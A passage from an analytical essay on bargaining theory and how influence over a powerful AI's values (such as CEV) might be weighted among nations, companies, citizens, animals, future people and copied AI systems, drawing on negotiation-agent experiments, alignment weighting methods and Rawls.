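Fairness rules can at least exclude some demands. Stastny and colleagues give the example of a choice between gains of 15/10 and 1/11. The second option has a smaller total, is less equal and leaves the worse-off party with less, so no impartial rule would favour it. The rules can also agree when the parties' positions are interchangeable. A coin toss between 40/10 and 10/40 would give each side 25 on average, and all three rules would accept it.

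Stastny and colleagues trained simple learning agents, not language models, on repeated games of this kind. Agents that knew only one rule often failed to cooperate with agents trained on another. Agents that could switch between rules cooperated significantly more, but flexible agents can also be exploited. If the second agent in the table will accept either plan, the first company can get 40 by building an agent that accepts only B and claiming that this is a matter of principle. If both companies build inflexible agents, they may get nothing.

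Later experiments suggest that a fair agent needs to be able to refuse. In *Be Selfish, But Wisely* (2023), some agents were trained only to maximise their own score, with partners that seldom walked away from a deal. These selfish agents exploited agents trained to consider fairness as well as their own score. Another selfish agent trained with a selfish partner and so faced more refusals. It scored well while letting its partners score well too.

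The agent in *A Fairness-Driven Method for Learning Human-Compatible Negotiation Strategies* (2024) resisted pressure better. It typically still reached an even split with opponents that demanded up to 80 percent of the surplus. But these opponents lowered their demands over time, because after each turn they recalculated the surplus from the last proposed split. One that first demanded 80 percent would next demand 80 percent of that, or 64 percent, and then 51 percent.

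Language models can discuss fairness, while Stastny and colleagues' agents could only observe each other's moves. The models in *PieArena* reached deals in 79 to 96 percent of negotiations. But nobody had trained them on conflicting fairness rules, so this is only indirect evidence that talking resolves such conflicts.

### Simulated stakes and assigned roles

Nearly all of these agents played for points, and losing points has no material consequences for a language model. Its behaviour can still depend on the amounts stated in its instructions. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) found that, in games that tested cooperation, larger stated payoffs moved most models further from standard strategies. We therefore can't assume that an agent that bargains reasonably over 100 units would do the same over a country's debts.

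The researchers also assigned the roles and told each agent exactly what its side wanted. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that real owners often can't say how much money they would accept for less safety. Owners may also change their minds during the talks or reject a deal their agent has made. A government's agent would have to weigh the interests of millions of people who disagree before it made its first offer. When a game gives the agent a single list of points, its designers have already done that weighing.

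People may also bargain differently once they know they are facing a machine. Qian and colleagues suggest that people who learn that agents concede easily may start to demand more from them. They also worry that repeatedly dealing with very aggressive agents could make people less likely to offer fair deals, even to each other.

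## What the evidence implies for an AI that allocates influence

The quarrel under *Moral Alignment* began when one commenter objected that CEV would unjustly count only human wishes, not those of animals. Another replied that this confused morality with game theory. On this view, humans count because they control what gets built and need one another's cooperation to build it, and anyone who cares about animals can use their own influence to help them. The sceptic pointed out that if CEV is a bargain among people whose cooperation the builders need, employees of AI companies and heads of state will count for far more than everyone else.

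The defender of equal weights admitted that this was a hard bargaining problem but thought equality had a good chance. Equal weight for each living human is the clearest focal point. People would want to audit the AI's instructions, and simple ones are easier to audit. Negotiators who haggle over complicated weights may also fail to agree, race each other to build the most powerful AI and lose everything. The sceptic still thought it much more likely that a few powerful people, some of them speaking for nations, would settle on an ad hoc distribution.

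### Who has been at the table

History mostly supports the sceptic. The great powers agreed on the UN's veto before the smaller states arrived, and the IMF's planners ranked the wartime allies before they had a formula. South Africa is the main exception, but its excluded majority could shut down much of the economy.

Talks about advanced AI in 2026 have also had few participants. On 29 September, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and no court can enforce it. On 4 October, Trump chose Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force" (Gizmodo, *Trump Names National Intelligence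 Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar*, 2026).

A few days before the accord, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, following a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping. Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the next exchange is due by November. The two countries have about a fifth of the world's people. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic also briefed the UN Security Council on 23 September, but a briefing gives governments no say in what the companies build.

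None of these agreements divides up influence over the future, so they are evidence about who gets invited but little evidence about weights. The sceptic guessed that outsiders would hear about the decisive talks only after they ended. Another commenter thought those talks had in effect begun, because companies are already choosing which values to train into their models and will probably choose the values of a far more powerful model in much the same way.

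### Yudkowsky's case for including everyone

In his 2004 paper, Yudkowsky starts with the programmers, who are ordinary people with no prior claim to a larger vote than anyone else. He then imagines a man called Dennis, who thinks it only fair that he should own the world. Yudkowsky asks third parties what to do about Dennis, but deletes their names from any advice they give. Since they can't recommend themselves as owners of the world, they have little reason to recommend Dennis.

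Yudkowsky imagines that al-Qaeda's programmers are about to build such an AI and are careful enough to fear their own mistakes. He asks what he would want them to do, and what they would want him to do if he were building it. They couldn't expect him to include only Muslims, so they would tell him to include the whole world, and he would tell them the same. He also dislikes giving wiser people more weight, because if even the best people aren't good enough as they are, the AI will have to extrapolate their wishes further, and it might as well do this for everyone.

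Deleting names creates a mild version of the ignorance that leads two regions to share oil revenue before a survey shows which of them has the oil. It stops Dennis from recommending extra weight for himself by name, but a rich person can still recommend weights in proportion to wealth, and a small state can still recommend one vote per country.

Yudkowsky's argument also covers only some projects. He excludes every project run by someone like Dennis and every project whose builders don't worry that they might be wrong. He then asks whether the rest would have anything to fight over, and says he doesn't know. The sceptic is talking about negotiations that include the projects he excludes.

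Arbital also argues that people with different values might agree on CEV while nobody has seen what it would produce, just as two physicists who disagree about the mass of an electron can agree on how to measure it. Such an agreement is easiest before anyone knows who will build the AI. Nobody knew in 2004, but a handful of companies and two governments can now see that they are ahead. Their position is closer to that of a region that has already found oil and so has less reason to agree to share it.

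A commenter on the same page starts from Yudkowsky's aim of avoiding conflict but argues that the obvious way to achieve it is to give each person enough influence that they have no reason to defect. Equal weights would instead take away most of the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator involved. By this reasoning, the weights should follow people's fallbacks, as they do in most of the bargaining models.

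Even with equal weights, the builders would keep some influence, because they write the first version of the process and can abandon it if they dislike the result. Yudkowsky would allow them about three tries, which he counts as 1.6 bits of influence (the base-2 logarithm of 3). If each try had an independent 10 percent chance of producing a future the builders especially liked, three tries would give them a 27 percent chance of getting at least one such future, and sixteen tries would give them an 81 percent chance.

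Equal weighting at the start might not last either. CEV could replace itself with whatever system people's improved wishes favoured, and Yudkowsky accepts that a selfish 80 percent of humanity might vote to disenfranchise the other 20 percent. He wouldn't build a safeguard against this into the first version, because he thinks programmers who fix the outcome in advance are taking over the world.

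### What an auditor could check

The evidence supports part of the defender's argument about simplicity. Negotiators often settle on simple formulas, such as equal contributions as a percentage of national product, or ministries in proportion to seats. But these formulas are rarely based on the number of people. "Give every living person equal weight" is a short instruction, but so are "give every signatory government equal weight" and "weight people by the shares they own". The last may be the easiest to audit, because a company already has a register of its shareholders, while nobody has a register of what eight billion people want.

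Research on coalitions suggests that party leaders may divide ministries by formula because supporters can count them, while bargaining hard over policy details that supporters can't easily judge. The parties to an AI agreement could similarly announce equal weights and then fight over how the AI extrapolates people's wishes, or over who may reject the result. CEV, for example, weights people equally in its main step and then has contributors check the result.

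Auditors would also have to confirm that the AI follows its instructions. Researchers can't yet reliably read a trained model's goals from its internals, so the reliability of a published rule depends on how well the AI was trained to follow it. If researchers learn to read those goals, AI could make some agreements much easier to keep. South Africa's white minority needed a constitution and a court because it couldn't otherwise trust the future majority, and a region that finds oil can break its promise to share. An AI that both sides trusted could carry out such promises for as long as they wanted.

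But better enforcement can make agreement harder to reach. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), the political scientist James Fearon argued that states bargain harder when they expect the terms to last a long time. A government may accept a poor deal on tariffs if it can renegotiate in ten years, but it has much more reason to hold out if an AI will enforce the terms for ever. Reliable enforcement would also preserve unequal weights just as well as equal ones.

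### When a race could ruin everyone

The defender's last argument was that quarrelling over weights could lead to a disastrous race. A commenter objected that nobody had given even a semi-rigorous argument that racing would sacrifice the future. Suppose it might, and two developers both know the odds. The winner of a race would get 100 units, and the stronger developer would have a 70 percent chance of winning. With some probability, the race would instead end in disaster and leave both with nothing. If the developers agree not to race, they can divide the 100 units safely.

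With a 50 percent risk of ruin, the two parties' fallbacks are 35 and 15, so an agreement produces a surplus of 50. Splitting that surplus equally gives them 60 and 40.

| Risk of ruin | Fallbacks | Negotiated shares | Share of everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70 / 30 | 70 / 30 | 0 |
| 50% | 35 / 15 | 60 / 40 | 0 |
| 90% | 7 / 3 | 52 / 48 | 0 |

A more dangerous race brings the two developers closer to equality, because the stronger one has less to fall back on if they don't reach a deal. Outsiders gain nothing from the danger unless they can start or prolong the race themselves or the developers care about them.

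The developers may also misjudge their chances. If each believes it has a 70 percent chance of winning, together they will want 140 units when the race carries no risk. They can agree only if they think the risk of ruin is at least about 29 percent. Developers who are confident about both winning and safety will therefore race, regardless of the weights proposed.

The defender would accept almost any reasonable allocation to prevent a race, because avoiding a fight matters far more than the exact terms of a fair settlement. But a powerful party can use the same argument to demand an extra 10 percent, since everyone else should be willing to concede that much to avoid a fight. Another commenter defends equal weights as a rallying point for people without power. They have the best chance of stopping a takeover if they all demand the same obvious allocation, and they lose that chance if vegans,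 longtermists and ancestor worshippers each insist on their own amendment first.

### If labour loses its value

The defender also pointed out that one person, one vote is already close to how humanity governs itself. A commenter replied that governments extended rights for selfish reasons, because countries grew richer and stronger when they let people's work and ideas flourish, and that AI could do that work instead. Noosphere89, a pseudonymous writer on LessWrong, similarly argues that selfishness is enough to make capitalism work well today, but may stop being enough if human labour becomes worthless or even a burden to employers.

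Under the bargaining models, this could happen quickly. Suppose owners and workers can produce 100 units together. Without a deal, the owners would have 20 units and the workers would have none. The surplus from a deal is 80, and splitting it equally gives the owners 60 units and the workers 40. Now suppose AI lets the owners produce 95 units alone. The surplus falls to 5, and the workers get 2.5. If AI then raises total production to 1,000 units, of which the owners could produce 995 alone, the workers still get 2.5.

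Growth helps the workers in this example only if they can still withhold something. In Acemoglu and Robinson's theory of the franchise, ordinary people have a second source of power, the threat of revolution, but that threat would also weaken if AI systems replaced soldiers and police.

The commenter's own example is weaker. In the 2000s, many Americans expected trade to make China democratic, and he thinks surveillance technology helped its government achieve growth without empowering the public. But China's growth in those years depended on the labour of hundreds of millions of people. This suggests that valuable labour isn't enough to win people a vote, but it doesn't show what happens to people who already have one.

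Rights can also outlast the conditions that produced them. Delaware no longer has the bargaining position it had in 1787, yet it keeps its two senators because nobody can take them away without its consent. Citizens could use their votes to secure a share of AI's benefits while employers still need their labor. They would then rely on courts and officials, or on an AI, to keep enforcing that share after they lost the power to strike.

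### How much weight each proposal gives people

Some ways of weighting people are already part of AI training. Companies commonly have people choose the better of two answers, train a second model to predict those choices, and then train the language model to give answers that the second model scores highly. Suppose 90 percent of the people consulted want blunt answers and 10 percent want gentle ones. Suppose also that the language model can vary its manner, and that each group is satisfied in proportion to how often it gets its way. The table applies three rules to this case. The yardstick is the share of answers that go a group's way divided by the group's share of the people.

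| Rule | Blunt answers | Yardstick for majority | Yardstick for minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average satisfaction | 100% | 1.1 | 0 |
| Highest minimum satisfaction | 50% | 0.56 | 5 |
| Highest product, each person counted | 90% | 1 | 1 |

The third rule is Nash's, which maximises the product of everyone's satisfaction, measured against a fallback of no answers at all. If x is the share of blunt answers, the product for the 100 people is x⁹⁰ × (1 − x)¹⁰, which is largest when x is 0.9, or 90 percent. Multiplying one satisfaction score per group instead of one per person would give 50 percent, the same as the second rule. So the choice between counting groups and counting people can matter more than whether the rule uses the minimum or the product.

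Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) used the second rule in *MaxMin-RLHF* and reported that it improved results for minority groups by more than 33 percent without making majorities worse off. This is better than the table suggests, presumably because some answers pleased both groups. Zhong, Deng and colleagues (2024) analysed the Nash product and the minimum, among other rules, in *Provable Multi-Party Reinforcement Learning with Diverse Human Feedback*. None of these methods gives any weight to people whose preferences nobody has collected.

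For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. The platform, Polis, sorts voters into groups with similar opinions and can rank a proposal by multiplying the groups' rates of agreement, so a small group's agreement counts as much as a large group's. Suppose 95 percent of a group of 800 and 30 percent of a group of 200 support one proposal, while 70 percent of each group support another. The first has more supporters (820 against 700), but the second ranks higher because its product is larger (0.49 against 0.285). Anthropic decided how to use the results, and the 96 percent of people who live outside the United States had no vote.

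Another approach is to give everyone an equal share to control separately. *In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic*, a forum post, lists a separate process for each person as one way to implement CEV. Yudkowsky had already rejected this as a starting point. He argued that a collective process could later decide to give everyone a domain of their own, but people who started with separate domains couldn't jointly rewrite the rules for how those domains interact. He also worried that an AI that followed only a six-month-old's own wishes might never help the child grow into an ordinary adult, because babies have no plan to become one.

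At the other extreme, *Gains from trade* proposes a rule that deliberately reflects power. In its example, a galactic republic bargains with a slug that may own one leaf. Giving their wishes equal weight would devote much of the galaxy's output to the slug, which the republic would never accept. The rule therefore scales each side's utility so that 0 is what it has without a deal and 1 is what it would have if it controlled the other side completely, then picks the outcome with the highest total. A leaf counts for almost nothing on the slug's scale, because the slug could gain a galaxy, but for a great deal on the republic's, because the republic could gain only a leaf.

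Commenters soon found a flaw. Suppose Alice has 51 units and Carol has 49, and both value each unit equally however many they have. Alice could gain at most 49, so each extra unit is worth 1/49 to her on the new scale. Carol could gain 51, so each is worth only 1/51 to her, and the rule gives all 100 units to Alice. The post argues that people who don't know whom they will meet should accept this risk, since they are as likely to win as to lose. Governments and companies usually have a good idea of whether they would win or lose.

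States could also set the weights by treaty. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (Forethought, 2025) examines a precedent. Intelsat was an international body that built and ran communications satellites, a technology in which the United States had a large lead. When it began in 1964, the United States had 61 percent of the votes, in line with its investment. Important decisions needed its consent and that of partners holding another 12.5 percent. The United States had about 6 percent of the world's people, so it scored about 10 on the yardstick. Its share later fell as other countries used the satellites more. A treaty on this model would give other countries some influence without requiring the leader to accept weights based on population, but people in countries that had nothing to invest would have almost none.

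### Mixing a headcount with equal gains

Negotiators don't have to choose a single rule. For the three countries sharing a power grid, a headcount gives 90/9/1 and equal gains gives 30/50/20. Counting each rule for half produces

A: ½ × 90 + ½ × 30 = 60

B: ½ × 9 + ½ × 50 = 29.5

C: ½ × 1 + ½ × 20 = 10.5.

A citizen of C now gets about 16 times as much as a citizen of A, compared with 60 times under equal gains. But B would refuse, because it would get less than the 30 units it has without a deal. B accepts only if the headcount makes up at most 20/41 of the mixture, or about 49 percent, so the obvious proposal of one half is slightly too high.

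The countries could avoid this problem by giving each country its fallback first and applying the mixture only to the surplus of 60 units. They would divide 30 of those units in proportion to population and 30 equally. The table compares the two versions and also shows the first version when the grid yields 400 units.

| Version | Units for A / B / C | Yardstick for A / B / C |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of the whole | 60 / 29.5 / 10.5 | 0.67 / 3.3 / 10.5 |
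| Mixture of the surplus only | 47 / 42.7 / 10.3 | 0.52 / 4.7 / 10.3 |
| Mixture of the whole, 400 units | 245 / 93 / 62 | 0.68 / 2.6 / 15.5 |

With 400 units, every country does better than its fallback even under the first version. A large surplus could help equality most in this way, because even the countries with the most bargaining power can accept a rule that partly counts people without losing. B could still hold out for the 150 units it would get from equal gains. C also prefers equal gains to a headcount, so only A would want more weight on population, and the countries would have to negotiate the fraction too.

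OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested a mixed rule of this kind on Theo Von's podcast in 2025, while calling it a crazy idea. Suppose the world's AI systems produced 20 quintillion tokens a year, where a token is roughly a word of output. The market would distribute 12 quintillion, and the other 8 quintillion would be split equally among 8 billion people, a billion each, to use or sell.

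That would divide 40 percent of the tokens by headcount. According to the *World Inequality Report 2022*, the richest tenth of the world's adults own about 76 percent of its wealth, and the poorest half own 2 percent. If people bought the remaining tokens in proportion to their wealth, the richest tenth would have about 50 percent of the total, a yardstick score of 5, and the poorest half would have 21 percent, a score of 0.42. Without the equal portion, the scores would be 7.6 and 0.04. The plan would help the poor a lot, but it shares out only what AI produces, and whoever trains the models would still control how they behave.

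### Future people, animals and AI systems

All of these figures cover only living humans. One commenter on *Moral Alignment* thought that leaving animals out and hoping humans would care for them was as silly as including only Americans and hoping they would care for foreigners. Another asked whether anyone would prefer an AI that gave half its weight to spiders, which seem to value a world full of prey dissolving in webs.

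The number of animals makes the problem harder. More than 25 billion chickens are alive at any time, so giving each one a vote would make them about three quarters of a joint electorate with humans. Arbital warns that including mammals from the start could make a mistake permanent. Leaving animals out can also be permanent because, as a commenter pointed out, nobody else would have standing to object if humanity's improved wishes never favoured the animals.

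Future people raise a different problem, because the decision affects how many of them there will be. Suppose one plan leads to 10 billion future people and another to 100 billion different ones. If both groups had votes, the second plan would probably win because it would create more of its own supporters. But without votes for either group, the living could use up resources that either would need.

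AI systems could also be copied. If each copy counted as a person, a company that ran 10 billion copies of a model would outvote the world's 8.2 billion people. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom discuss this problem in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021). It is an extreme version of a country splitting in two to gain an extra veto. Giving the whole family of copies a single vote would remove the incentive to make copies for votes, but if each copy had its own experiences, it would also treat billions of minds as one.

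The commenter who said that humans count because they have to cooperate made an exception for powerful AI systems that humans are cooperating with. By that reasoning, an AI would get a share if it could refuse to help and none if it could not, whether or not it felt anything.

### Rawls's objection to threat advantage

Rawls objected to this way of deciding who gets what, writing in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that "to each according to his threat advantage" is not a conception of justice. One of his targets was the philosopher Richard Braithwaite, who had used game theory to divide evenings between two musicians separated by a thin wall. Luke plays the piano and Matthew plays the trumpet. Each would rather play alone, but Matthew prefers both of them playing at once to silence, while Luke prefers silence. Matthew can therefore threaten to play every night, and Braithwaite's solution gives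 him about three evenings in five.

Rawls thought Matthew's taste for noise had nothing to do with fairness. Bargaining theory starts from whatever the parties would have without an agreement, and he argued that we first need a morally acceptable starting point. His original position is meant to supply one, because people who don't know whether they are Matthew or Luke can't threaten each other.

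Rawls's objection counts against part of the case for CEV, but not against the sceptic, who was predicting what powerful people would do and never called it just. According to Arbital, CEV leaves out animals and the dead partly because they can't protest. Uncontacted tribes can't protest either, but CEV includes them, mainly because ignoring them would be unkind. Someone who accepts Rawls's objection would want a moral reason, such as kindness, for every exclusion.

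A fair starting point doesn't give a strong party any reason to accept it. But a party can choose not to use an advantage. In Hoffman and Spitzer's experiments, controllers usually made that choice when a coin toss had given them their position, but far fewer did when they believed they had earned it. The companies now leading in AI very likely believe they have earned their advantage.
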